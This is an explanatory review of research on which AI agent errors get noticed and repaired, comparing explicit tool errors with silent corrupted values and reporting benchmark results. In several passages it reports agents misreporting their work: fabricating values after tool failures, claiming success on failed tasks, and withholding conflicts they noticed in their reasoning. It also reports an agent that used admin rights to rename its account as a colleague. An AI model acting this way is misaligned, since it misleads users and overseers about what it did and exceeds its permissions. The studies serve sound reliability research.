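# Detectability and severity as predictors of which AI agent errors get repaired

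## Agent errors, error signals and severity

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Agents make many mistakes and repair some without help. According to one view, repair depends mainly on whether a mistake produces a visible signal, such as a crash, a failed test or an error page. Wrong assumptions that produce no signal would then persist, however serious they are.

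Suppose an agent has to write a program that reads a year of a company's payments from a file and prints the total for each month. The agent misspells the name of a software library in the import line, and it assumes that the dates in the file are month first when they are day first. The misspelling stops the program on its first run, with a message that gives the missing library and the line number, and the agent corrects the word. The date error doesn't stop the program if no payment falls later than the twelfth of a month, because every date is valid under both readings. The program then reads 3 April as 4 March, runs to the end and prints monthly totals that look ordinary but are wrong.

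The misspelling is an *explicit* error because it comes with an *error signal*, which is output from the environment that marks something as wrong. The assumption about dates has no such signal, so it is a *silent* error.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, which Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, set out formally. At step t the model writes some reasoning rₜ and takes an action aₜ, such as a tool call or a mouse click. The environment returns an observation oₜ: the tool's response, the text of a page, a screenshot. The sequence of all these from start to finish is the *run*, or trajectory. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution π that depends on the goal g and the run so far:

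aₜ₊₁ ∼ π( · | g, o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Each step adds reasoning, an action and an observation, and only the observation comes from outside the model. The model generates the other two, so a wrong belief tends to reappear in them. Once the agent has written that the dates are month first, that sentence is part of the context for every later action. The agent may still find a contradiction when it rereads its reasoning, and a user may step in, but in an unattended run the agent learns of its mistakes mainly from observations.

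*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in its history, next to all the other text, and triggers nothing special inside the agent.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computers have long had separate words for a problem, its cause and its consequence. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the payments task, the failure is the delivery of the wrong monthly totals. The error is the false belief about dates, together with the misread dates in the program's memory. Somebody has to judge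 what the fault is, which might be a habit that the model picked up in training or a file without documentation.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three words to agent runs. Distinguishing them matters there because many errors never cause a failure. The program may not use the erroneous part of the state, or may overwrite it. If the user had asked for the yearly total, the date error would have made no difference, since swapping day and month doesn't change the year. The run would have reached its goal with the error still in it. So *task recovery*, in which a run succeeds despite an earlier error, differs from *repair*, the removal of the error.

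Avižienis and colleagues also divide errors into detected and latent ones. An error is detected if an error message or signal indicates its presence, and latent otherwise. It therefore counts as detected even if the agent receives the message and carries on regardless. Other authors use "detected" to describe the agent's reaction. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models, deliberately making a tool fail in most of them (fault injection). There, "detection" means that the agent treated a tool's result as a problem. *Noticing* is a plainer word for that reaction, and "explicit" and "silent" can then describe the signal.

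A silent error can still be easy to find. Suppose every payment in the file fell on the fifth of the month. If the program reads the dates month first, the twelve dates become 1 May to 12 May, and it reports a whole year's payments in May. Nothing in that table is labelled as an error, but it conflicts with the agent's belief, and an attentive reader would see the conflict at once. Such an observation is *contradicting evidence*. *Detectability* is the degree to which the information available to the agent, including error signals and contradicting evidence, reveals the error, whether or not the agent notices. An error signal usually makes an error highly detectable, but silent errors range from obvious to invisible.

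### Four senses of severity

People call an error severe for different reasons. One is the *size of the deviation*, the distance between the wrong value and the right one. One fault in Kraishan's experiment silently changes a returned number by 20 to 60 percent. By this measure, a 60 percent error is more severe than a 20 percent error, regardless of the consequences of either.

Another measure of severity is the *effect on the task*. The misspelt library name is about as severe as an error can be by this measure, because the program produces nothing until somebody corrects it. The date error makes monthly totals wrong but does not affect a yearly total.

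Severity can also mean *difficulty of repair*, which Woo and colleagues' classification of tool errors illustrates. If a data service returns a 503 code, the agent may only need to repeat the same request. If an edit fails because the agent left the text to replace empty, the agent needs to change that argument. If a service returns a 403 because the request lacks an access token, the agent has nothing useful to try and should stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues also have a class for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, where no single next action is correct.

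Severity also includes the *harm done* outside the task. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not undo the renaming.

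An error can be severe in one of these senses and mild in another. The misspelt import is a tiny deviation that stops the whole task, but it is easy to repair and harms nobody. Formal schemes can also mix the senses. Avižienis and colleagues' integrity criterion for grading failures combines the extent of data corruption with the ability to recover from it, so a single grade covers both size and difficulty of repair.

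Of the senses of severity, harm is the least likely to help an agent at the moment of error. Reason argues in the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that circumstances largely determine how badly a human error turns out. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster loses nothing. An operator at Chernobyl in 1986 made the same sort of slip in moving a control, and it was part of the chain of events that destroyed the reactor. If the slip is the same in both cases, the harm that follows does little to help the person notice it when making it.

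### The claim in two parts

The view that signals matter and severity does not contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

- An error signal raises the chance of repair. Of two errors that are otherwise alike, agents more often repair the one that comes with a signal.
- Severity adds little among errors with the same signal. Agents repair serious crashes about as often as trivial ones, and serious silent errors about as rarely as trivial silent ones.

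The cleanest test of the claim about signals is to give agents the same fault, with an error message for some and without one for others. Comparing errors that agents happen to make is weaker evidence because those errors can differ in more than the signal. The misspelling affects a single word, while the mistaken belief about the date may have shaped half the program before anything looks odd.

Testing the claim about severity requires the opposite design, which holds the signal constant and varies the severity. Raw counts are misleading because an error that stops a program is both severe in its effect on the task and very likely to print a message. A study could therefore find that agents repair severe errors more often only because crashes print messages. The claim might also hold for one sense of severity but not another.

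Kraishan states a version of the view in the heading "Detection depends on visibility, not severity". Agents in that experiment did notice explicit failures more often than silent ones, and they noticed three kinds of explicit failure at almost the same rate. But those three (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) differ mostly in what the agent has to do next, which is severity in the sense of difficulty of repair. The comparison does not grade the faults by size or harm, so the heading is broader than the evidence. The comparison also concerns noticing, which comes well before repair.

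Both claims become untestable if "detectable" means "was detected". An agent must detect an error to correct it deliberately, so nearly all repaired errors would count as detectable by definition, and anyone could explain an unrepaired error by declaring it undetectable afterwards. Detectability should therefore be judged from the information the agent had, before looking at what the agent did. Fault injection allows this because the experimenter decides whether a message appears. Kraishan adds a safeguard for judging whether the agent noticed the error. The language model that judges the agent's reaction is shown one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and is not told whether the experiment had injected a fault. In ordinary runs, someone has to read the observations and decide how clearly they revealed the error, and hindsight makes that harder.

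Psychologists have long studied a similar question about human errors. Reason separates slips and lapses, where a sound plan is carried out wrongly, from mistakes, where the action follows the plan but the plan is wrong. The misspelt import resembles a slip, and the date belief resembles a mistake. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews the early experiments. In Allwood's 1984 study, sixteen people solving statistical problems caught 87 percent of their execution errors and 52 percent of their wrong choices of method. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) watched people use a database and found that the gap varied with the condition. In one condition, subjects missed 5 percent of slips and lapses and 32 percent of mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge; in the other, they missed 16 and 18 percent. Alexander's own analysis of 245 aviation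 incidents found no significant difference between slips, lapses and mistakes in who caught them, and air traffic control caught more than half of each. That sample is skewed, however, because a slip that a pilot corrects at once rarely becomes an incident report. In engineering, Avižienis and colleagues similarly treat the detectability of a failure and the severity of its consequences as separate viewpoints. Their methods of evaluation include failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure for identifying and ranking the ways a system can fail.

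An older experiment complicates the claim about severity. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people thought aloud as they worked, and they most often found their own errors by noticing that a calculation had given an extreme value. No error message appeared for large or small errors, yet people noticed large ones because of their size. If agents behave similarly, size will predict which silent errors get repaired, and the claim will fail as worded. A defender could reasonably reply that size matters only because it makes an error more detectable, but this replaces "signal" with "detectability", which is much harder to measure.

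### From signal to repair

An error signal leads to a repair only if the agent notices it, finds the cause and removes the error, and the agent can fail at any of these steps. Earlier work uses similar divisions. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the analysis of reactor accidents splits an operator's recovery action into two phases, one of which is diagnosis. Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of faults during development into verification, diagnosis and correction.

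Write S for the existence of a signal, N for noticing, C for finding the cause and R for removing the error. The probability that an error passes through all four stages is

P(S, N, C, R) = P(S) × P(N | S) × P(C | S, N) × P(R | S, N, C)

where each factor after the first is the chance of passing a stage for errors that have passed the earlier ones. Take some invented figures. Suppose that 60 percent of errors produce a signal, that agents notice 90 percent of those, find the cause of 80 percent of the ones they notice, and remove 75 percent of the ones whose cause they find. The product is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.324, so agents repair about 32 percent of all errors by this route.

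Agents can also repair silent errors. If they notice 30 percent of these, then find the causes and remove the errors at the same rates as for explicit errors, this adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.072, bringing the total repaired to about 40 percent of all errors. The claim about signals concerns the repair rate within each group, which here is 54 percent for explicit errors and 18 percent for silent ones. These rates differ only because agents notice explicit errors more often. In practice, a good error message also helps agents find the cause, for example by printing the line that failed. But agents can still fail to repair errors they have noticed. If they removed only 10 percent of the errors whose cause they had found, they would repair about 7 percent of explicit errors despite noticing 90 percent.

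Wang and colleagues found that the last stages typically failed when the agent responded to a flagged problem by making a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan. The problem then came back in another form.

Because the formula is a strict product of stages, it gives zero probability to repairs made without recognising the error. Duan and colleagues mark each error's onset, recognition and recovery. In one run, an agent searching for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types "SEA" there at step 4, recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. But of the 725 errors in their data from which agents recovered, 172 had no observable point of recognition. In their example, an agent already knows which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between the two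 pages before picking the right one. Some agents may have noticed the error without showing it in words or actions, while others probably got past it by carrying on with the task.

Studies also measure different things under the names "repair" and "recovery". Wang and colleagues check whether a response removed the wrong state. Duan and colleagues are more lenient and accept a valid alternative path around the obstacle. Kraishan counts a trial as recovered if the environment ends in the same state as in a separate fault-free run of the same model. This measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs agree only 63.3 percent of the time. It also misses cases where the agent reads a false value and only reports it to the user, because that doesn't change the environment. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents whose tools return silent errors, reports how often agents notice the errors and what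 share of their normal performance they retain. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools in parallel, scores both locating an error and recovering from it.

Measures of recovery differ most in whether they count runs or errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a run as recovered only if it solves the task after its first mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tracks each error separately. In a sample of 50 failed runs, it excludes the one critical error in each and finds that agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors, or 62 percent. Scored by task outcome, the same 50 runs have a recovery rate of zero because they all failed.

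## How often agents notice failures with and without an error message

Kraishan measured whether an agent noticed a failure separately from what it did next and from the outcome of the task. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate small simulated systems such as a file system, a trading account or a car. Each system is a Python program that keeps its own state, so the experimenter can check afterwards whether a file was moved or an order was placed. Of 400 candidate tasks, 312 met the study's conditions, which included having a known solution and using software that runs locally. Kraishan sampled 24 of these, balanced across the systems. A typical task has five successive user requests, and the agent may make at most 15 tool calls.

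The six models form three pairs, from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair has an instruct model, which answers directly, and a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking first. Each model attempted each of the 24 tasks twice under each of five conditions, for 240 trials per model and 1,440 across the six. The other 480 trials repeat the design for the two Claude models with an extra line in the prompt asking them to check each result. The extra line did not change how often they noticed faults.

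In one of the five conditions nothing goes wrong. Each of the others injects a fault:

- *Timeout*: the call fails with a timeout error.
- *Missing tool*: the tool disappears from the agent's list, and the call returns a message that it is unavailable.
- *Renamed parameter*: the tool rejects the call because of an unknown argument, as if an update had renamed one.
- *Corrupted value*: the call succeeds and returns a result of the right type and shape with the wrong content. A number may have moved, for example, or a list may have lost an item.

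Only the corrupted value produces no error message. Each fault occurs once, usually early in the run (the median is the third step). The missing tool and the renamed parameter can occur only if the agent calls a particular tool, which happened in 71 and 74 percent of their trials, respectively. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

### The no-fault baseline

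Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand to check the language model that judged the agents' reactions. The first scheme had three labels: no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing an anomaly but explaining it away. The model's labels agreed poorly with Kraishan's (κ = 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With a plain yes or no to whether the agent treated the result as a problem, κ rose to 0.69, and the labels matched on 85.9 percent of the 92 trials that both had coded. That is good enough to compare conditions that differ by 30 points, but not to interpret a difference of two or three.

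Agents also report problems when there are none. In the fault-free runs, the judge coded a call from the middle of the run in the same way. When that call had succeeded, agents treated its result as a problem 26.8 percent of the time. Without such a baseline, an agent that reported a problem with every result would get a perfect score for noticing failures. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of mathematical agents, measures a similar quantity called the "false-distrust rate".

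With a corrupted value, agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8 percent of trials, and with an explicit error in 91.3 percent. Some of those reactions would have occurred anyway. Suppose that agents complain for unrelated reasons at the same rate q in faulty runs as in clean ones, and that p is the share of faults they really notice. The observed rate r is then

r = p + (1 − p)q, so p = (r − q) / (1 − q)

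For corrupted values this gives (0.588 − 0.268) / 0.732, or about 44 percent, and for explicit errors about 88 percent. The assumption is crude, because an agent that sees a real error message has less reason to complain about something else. Even so, by this estimate agents notice explicit errors about twice as often as corrupted values, which is a larger ratio than that of the raw rates.

### Signal and severity

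In the results for each condition below, "recovered" means the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model, and extra steps are relative to that model's fault-free runs.

| Condition | Error message | Noticed | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | no | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | yes | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | yes | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
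| Renamed parameter | yes | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted value | no | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Of the three explicit faults, a timeout lets the agent repeat the call, a renamed parameter requires it to rewrite the call, and a missing tool requires another plan. The missing tool is the hardest to get around but doesn't stand out in the "noticed" column, which suggests that agents don't pay more attention to harder faults. The rate for the corrupted value is 32 points below all three. The fairest comparison is with the timeout, because both faults occurred at a median of step 2, when agents had seen about the same amount of the task.

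This supports the view that visibility matters more than severity, but only for difficulty of repair and among errors that agents notice nine times out of ten. Severity can't raise that rate much further. It could matter more among silent errors, many of which agents miss, but Kraishan gives a single rate for all corrupted values, whether a number changed by 20 percent or by 60.

Agents probably notice some failures without an error message much more often than others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate of these failures runs from 45.7 to 71.2 percent, compared with 88.3 to 94.1 percent for explicit errors, and the smaller number of trials explains only part of the difference in width. Some corrupted values contradict something else in the run. Kraishan mentions a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a list that was longer a moment earlier. For other corrupted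 values, the agent has nothing to compare them with.

A timeout gives the agent an error message, but it also differs from a corrupted value in giving the agent no value to use. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested these two differences separately, with agents that worked with real files, databases and a local web server. At the same point in 27 tasks, the tool returned misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. The agents fabricated answers, meaning that they asserted wrong or unsupported values as fact, in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with the message.

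Agents fabricated answers about as often after an empty result, which also has no error message, as after an explicit denial. Most of the difference in this experiment therefore came from the plausible data, and little came from the missing message. This favours detectability over the error signal as a predictor, though fabrication is a later step that depends only partly on whether the agent noticed the failure.

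Empty results can mislead agents. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent configurations on ten scenarios for each type of fault. When a tool silently returned nothing, the agents passed an average of 4.2 out of ten scenarios. To pass, an agent had to treat the result as missing data rather than conclude that the thing it was looking for did not exist.

### Tests with other and newer models

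Across all their scenarios, Mazumder and Lia found a gap much like Kraishan's. Their five configurations, built on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, passed about 92 percent of scenarios with execution faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions, but about 48 percent of those with silent faults in the data. In one silent-fault scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labeled with the year. Three configurations presented this figure as current, while the other two noticed the year and gave about 1.43 billion. An explicit error does not guarantee a pass, since Llama, the weakest agent, passed only three of the ten timeout scenarios.

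*RITE* covers ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It gives every model the same recorded history up to the faulty result, so they can't differ in how they reached it. The models noticed 21 to 34 percent of silent failures and 47 to 59 percent of explicit ones. These rates are all lower than Kraishan's, partly because *RITE* uses a stricter definition, under which the agent must both identify the anomaly and act on it. Some of its explicit failures, such as an empty argument, are also less obvious than an error message. But every model noticed explicit failures more often than silent ones, by 24 to 33 percentage points, compared with 32.5 in Kraishan's experiment.

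Newer models still accept plausible false values. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, rewrote web search results to contain a wrong answer easily confused with the right one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each gave the wrong answer in their replies about half the time. Sometimes the agent had no better information, but the models also adopted the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The experiment had no condition with an error message, so it measures how often agents accept silent errors but not how much an error message would help.

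### Noticing and recovery come apart

Agents did not consistently recover more often from the faults they noticed more often. They recovered least often from the missing tool, though they noticed it as often as the other explicit faults. They noticed corrupted values least often but recovered from them as often as from timeouts.

To score recovery, Kraishan counts the fields on which the final state of the environment, Sₐ, matches that of the fault-free run, Sᵣ:

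A = (number of fields in Sᵣ that have the same value in Sₐ) / (number of fields in Sᵣ)

A trial counts as recovered only if A = 1, so a single differing field fails it. Because of this strictness and the randomness of the models, even fault-free runs often disagree. Agreement between them is 84.4 percent for the Claude instruct model but 41.7 percent for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen reasoning model. A fault has to change the results a lot to be distinguishable from this variation, and only the missing tool clearly did.

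Difficulty of repair made a large difference to whether agents recovered from a failure, but none to whether they noticed it. Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can restore a lost tool. According to the method description, however, calls after the fault behave normally. If the tool did work again on the next call, some agents may have failed because they believed the error message and never retried. The missing-tool fault combines an error message with a loss that is, or appears to be, permanent. Another benchmark, ToolMaze, varies the two separately.

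The experiment by Kaynar and colleagues shows the same pattern in the agents' final answers. Refused permissions and timeouts both came with an explicit error. When a permission was refused on every retry, agents gave the correct answer in 6.6 percent of runs and honestly reported failure or gave no result in 78.1 percent. After a timeout, when each retry had a 50 percent chance of working, they were correct in 60 percent.

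Kraishan also tested whether noticing a fault helps agents recover from it. Among trials with the same fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, with an odds ratio of 1.51. For an agent with a 55 percent chance of recovering, that would mean a rise to about 65 percent. Part of this association reflects differences between models, because the ratio fell to 1.29 when the analysis also held the model fixed. That would mean a rise to about 61 percent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.098). Comparing recovery rates across all faults is misleading, because agents noticed nearly every missing tool, the fault they recovered from least, and missed many corrupted values, which rarely affected the end state. In that comparison, agents recovered in 55.6 percent of the trials in which they noticed the fault and in 55.7 percent of those in which they did not.

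### What the end state leaves out

The 60.4 percent recovery rate for corrupted values can make agents look better at handling silent errors than they are, because it doesn't count a trial as a failure when the agent only reports a false value to the user. If a tool returns 18 litres of fuel when the true figure is 30, and the agent tells the user 18, the trial still counts as recovered.

The fault alters only the value a call returns, even when the call also changes the environment. If the agent places an order and the confirmation shows the wrong price, the order still goes through correctly. A corrupted value can change the end state only if the agent uses it in a later action. This also weakens the test of whether noticing a fault helps, because in many of those trials there was no damage for an attentive agent to undo.

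Results differ when a study grades the agent's answer instead of the environment. Kaynar and colleagues ran four models on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs, and compared each final answer with the truth. Agents fabricated answers most often when they received partial results, in 38.3 percent of those runs. In one example, the agent had to add up a company's revenue but received only half of the rows. It reported a total of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least overall, in 5.5 percent of runs, but did so in 27.2 percent of runs with partial results.

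An agent can also reach the correct end state after skipping required work. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents had to read certain files, then file an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. They also had to verify the result and return a short structured report on what they had done. Of 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 318 reached the correct state but failed the full requirements, and in 311 of those the agent had not done all the required reading. The prompt supplied the exact text to write, so an agent could produce a correct report without looking at the evidence for it. A check of the end state would have passed all 318 runs, although their failures were mostly lapses in procedure rather than false values.

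### Reasoning models and their siblings

Kraishan compared reasoning models, which think before they act, with instruct models from the same family in 450 pairs of trials, each matched on task and fault. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates were about the same, with the reasoning models 2.4 points lower (interval from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher).

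The drop in how often agents notice failures is 16.6 points for the Qwen model family, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Only the Qwen result is solid, because the Claude difference disappears under another reasonable analysis and DeepSeek's is too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote a tool call into its message as text, where nothing would execute it.

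The measure also misses faults that an agent notices but doesn't mention. If the judge read only the agents' replies, it could have missed problems that a reasoning model noted in its thinking but left out of its reply.

Yang and colleagues also found that models often notice a failure without reporting it. They corrupted the output of a web search, a program that executes code, and a second language model that summarised documents. With all three tools, the Qwen3 reasoning models adopted fewer plausible false values than the instruct versions. For the larger pair, the adoption rate fell from 75.7 to 57.7 percent in web search and from 37.9 to 19.2 percent in code execution. When the reasoning models did pass on a corrupted calculation, they still mentioned a conflict in their thinking in 88 to 96 percent of cases and included the correct value there in 64 to 73 percent. Yet across all the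 models tested in search and code execution, only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user about it.

These results are more consistent with models not telling the user everything they work out than with reasoning making agents less observant. However, adopting a false value and failing to mention a fault are different outcomes, and they were measured on different tasks.

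Kaynar and colleagues ran the same four models with and without written reasoning. The share of correct answers was nearly the same, at 45.6 percent with reasoning and 45.5 percent without, but fabricated answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent without it. The extra fabrications replaced honest admissions of failure. So although Kraishan found that both kinds of model recover equally often, they could still differ in how truthfully they report, because a check of the environment does not cover their reports.

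### Whether agents admit that they failed

An agent can also fail a task without reporting it. In one small experiment, two models each attempted four simple web tasks 20 times, including logging in to a site and deleting items from a page. A program compared the agent's final claim with the page. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and it never reported a failure. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, often logged in and then clicked the link that logged it out. In 34 of 89 runs, it ended by claiming success.

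Mistral Small honestly reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs when the experimenter made it obvious by cutting off the login session midway, which brought back the login page. This is consistent with the view that visibility matters, but the evidence is thin. One person ran the experiment, and Mistral Small never failed the login task when left alone, so its visible and silent failures come from different tasks. The Llama model's failure rate ranged from 10 to 60 percent between sessions, and the provider has since withdrawn the model.

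Larger studies confirm that agents often claim success wrongly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly declare a task complete did so falsely in 75.8 percent of their failures on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer apps. More capable agents are not necessarily better at reporting failure. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it failed 71 times.

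*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the error message on honesty. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply, and made the tool return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or invented a reason for withholding one. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, none of the responses to a server error or a timeout was dishonest. When the tool failed silently, reporting success, the rate ranged from 3.5 percent for a cut-off response to 45.3 percent for a value replaced by the word "[REDACTED]".

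Even with an error message, however, agents do not always report a failure honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool call that had plainly failed and asked for a reply to the user. Without special instructions about honesty, the models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8 percent of responses. The rate was 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The first three models tested, including those two, made false claims mostly when the request pressed them to hide the failure or to choose between fixed answers. Their rate reached 85 percent for forced choices and was close to zero for neutral requests. Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference.

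## Error messages and lasting faults compared in one experiment

In Kraishan's experiment, the only fault that clearly lowered recovery was a missing tool, which combined an error message with an apparently lasting loss. Separating the effects of the two requires testing both brief and lasting faults, each with and without an error message. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with this design, called ToolMaze.

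A *transient* fault in ToolMaze affects only the first call to a tool, so the agent can get a good result by calling again. A *permanent* fault affects every call to that tool, so the agent has to find another way to do the task or, if there is none, stop and report the problem. Permanent faults are therefore more severe in the sense that they are harder to repair, but they don't make a wrong value larger or its consequences worse.

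### How ToolMaze works

The benchmark has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services, such as currency conversion, flight booking and control of household devices. Language models combined these tools into 400 tasks. Each task is a directed acyclic graph, in which every node is a tool call, every arrow carries data from one call to a later one, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A language model writes the user request to fit the graph after the graph is built. This order lets the researchers list every valid sequence of calls in advance, so an agent that departs from the usual sequence can get credit if it follows another valid one.

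There are 100 tasks of each of four types:

- *Single chain*: about five calls in a row, with no alternatives.
- *Substitute*: one step has a direct replacement, usually a second tool that does the same job.
- *Detour*: one part of the task has two separate routes, each of which takes several tools.
- *Multi-branch*: a longer task of about eleven calls with several such choices, which gives an average of six valid routes.

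Each task also specifies which tool will fail and what it will return, so every model receives the same faulty response. If the agent can choose between equivalent tools, the first one it calls fails and the others keep working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck. This rule applies separately to each branch of a multi-branch task, so a run can include more than one fault.

Explicit faults return an error code and a short message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" for a transient fault or "Tool Permanently Removed" for a permanent one. An agent that reads the message can often tell whether retrying is worthwhile.

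Silent faults return a well-formed response with wrong content in the fields that later steps need. A language model wrote these responses by following nine recipes. One recipe produces values that break physical or common sense, such as a negative price. Another produces contradictions, such as a count of ten items beside an empty list, and a third produces a record that was updated before it was created. The instructions required that common sense or basic logic be enough to expose each fault, so these errors are meant to be highly detectable, unlike the corrupted values in Kraishan's experiment that the agent had nothing to compare with. Transient and permanent silent faults follow the same recipes, so an agent can't tell them apart on the first call.

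The main measure is the Perturbation Recovery Rate (PRR). For each run τ under a given kind of fault, let E(τ) be 1 if the agent met the fault and 0 otherwise, and let R(τ) be 1 if it responded with a valid recovery strategy. Then

PRR = Σ R(τ)E(τ) / Σ E(τ)

Both sums exclude runs in which the agent never reached the faulty tool. Three responses count as recovery: retrying after a transient fault, switching to an alternative route, and stopping when the task has become impossible. The agent doesn't have to finish the task correctly afterwards. Recovery is broader than repair, since an agent that stops hasn't removed the fault, but its advantage is that every fault has a correct response. An agent that meets a permanent fault on a single chain can still score by stopping.

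### Recovery from the four kinds of fault

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 25 steps per task. They report the average recovery rate for each of the two explicit faults and the gap between that rate and the one for its silent counterpart. Subtracting the gap from the explicit rate gives the silent rate. All of these runs used a prompt that warned of tool failures, and the warning improved every model's overall score.

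| | Transient | Permanent | Cost of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit fault | 81.4% | 38.1% | 43.3 points |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% | 10.1 points |
| Benefit of the signal | 53.8 points | 20.5 points | |

The average effect of the signal is (53.75 + 20.54) / 2, or about 37 points. The average effect of permanence is (43.32 + 10.11) / 2, or about 27 points. By this measure the signal matters more, but difficulty of repair also has a considerable effect. Agents recovered from more than four in five of the explicit errors that were easy to repair and fewer than two in five of those that were hard to repair. For explicit errors in this experiment, this contradicts the claim that severity adds little among errors with the same signal.

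The averages don't show that visibility and permanence interact. Permanence lowers the result by about 43 points when the fault is visible and about 10 when it is silent. So an error message helps much more when a simple retry would solve the problem.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit of error messages among permanent faults to a floor effect. Recovery from explicit permanent faults is already low, so it has less room to fall when the message disappears. The recovery rates support this explanation. Agents recovered from only 27.7% of silent transient faults, so permanence could not lower recovery by 43.3 points among silent faults, as it did among explicit ones. Some interaction in percentage points was therefore unavoidable.

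One explanation for the floor effect is that the signal and permanence act at different stages. Suppose the signal affects only whether an agent notices the fault, and permanence affects only whether it copes with a fault it has noticed. The recovery rate is then the product of two probabilities, and permanence should reduce it by the same proportion for both explicit and silent faults. Among explicit faults, the permanent rate is 38.12 / 81.44, or 47 percent, of the transient rate. The same proportion of 27.69 is 13.0 percent, so permanence should lower recovery from silent faults by about 15 points, but it lowered it by 10. Permanence lowered recovery by 33 points more among explicit faults than among silent ones, and the two-stage account explains about 29 of those points.

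The small remainder may come from the scoring. On a single chain, an agent that stops at the first odd value counts as recovered if the fault is permanent, but as failed if the fault is transient, because it should have retried. With the warning prompt, at least six of the nine models scored higher on silent permanent faults than on silent transient ones in these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.0 percent on the permanent faults and 8.4 percent on the transient ones.

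ToolMaze doesn't directly measure whether agents notice a fault, so this account is an inference. It also doesn't hold for every run. In one task with a permanently corrupted date converter, an agent recognised that the date was wrong but still went on to call a later tool that it should not have called.

### What makes a permanent fault hard

The cost of permanence depends heavily on what else the agent could do. The detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with the warning, show this:

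| Task type | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 92.6% | 25.8% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Substitute | 90.3% | 61.1% | 52.1% | 45.7% |
| Detour | 98.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Multi-branch | 81.5% | 33.9% | 29.4% | 28.9% |

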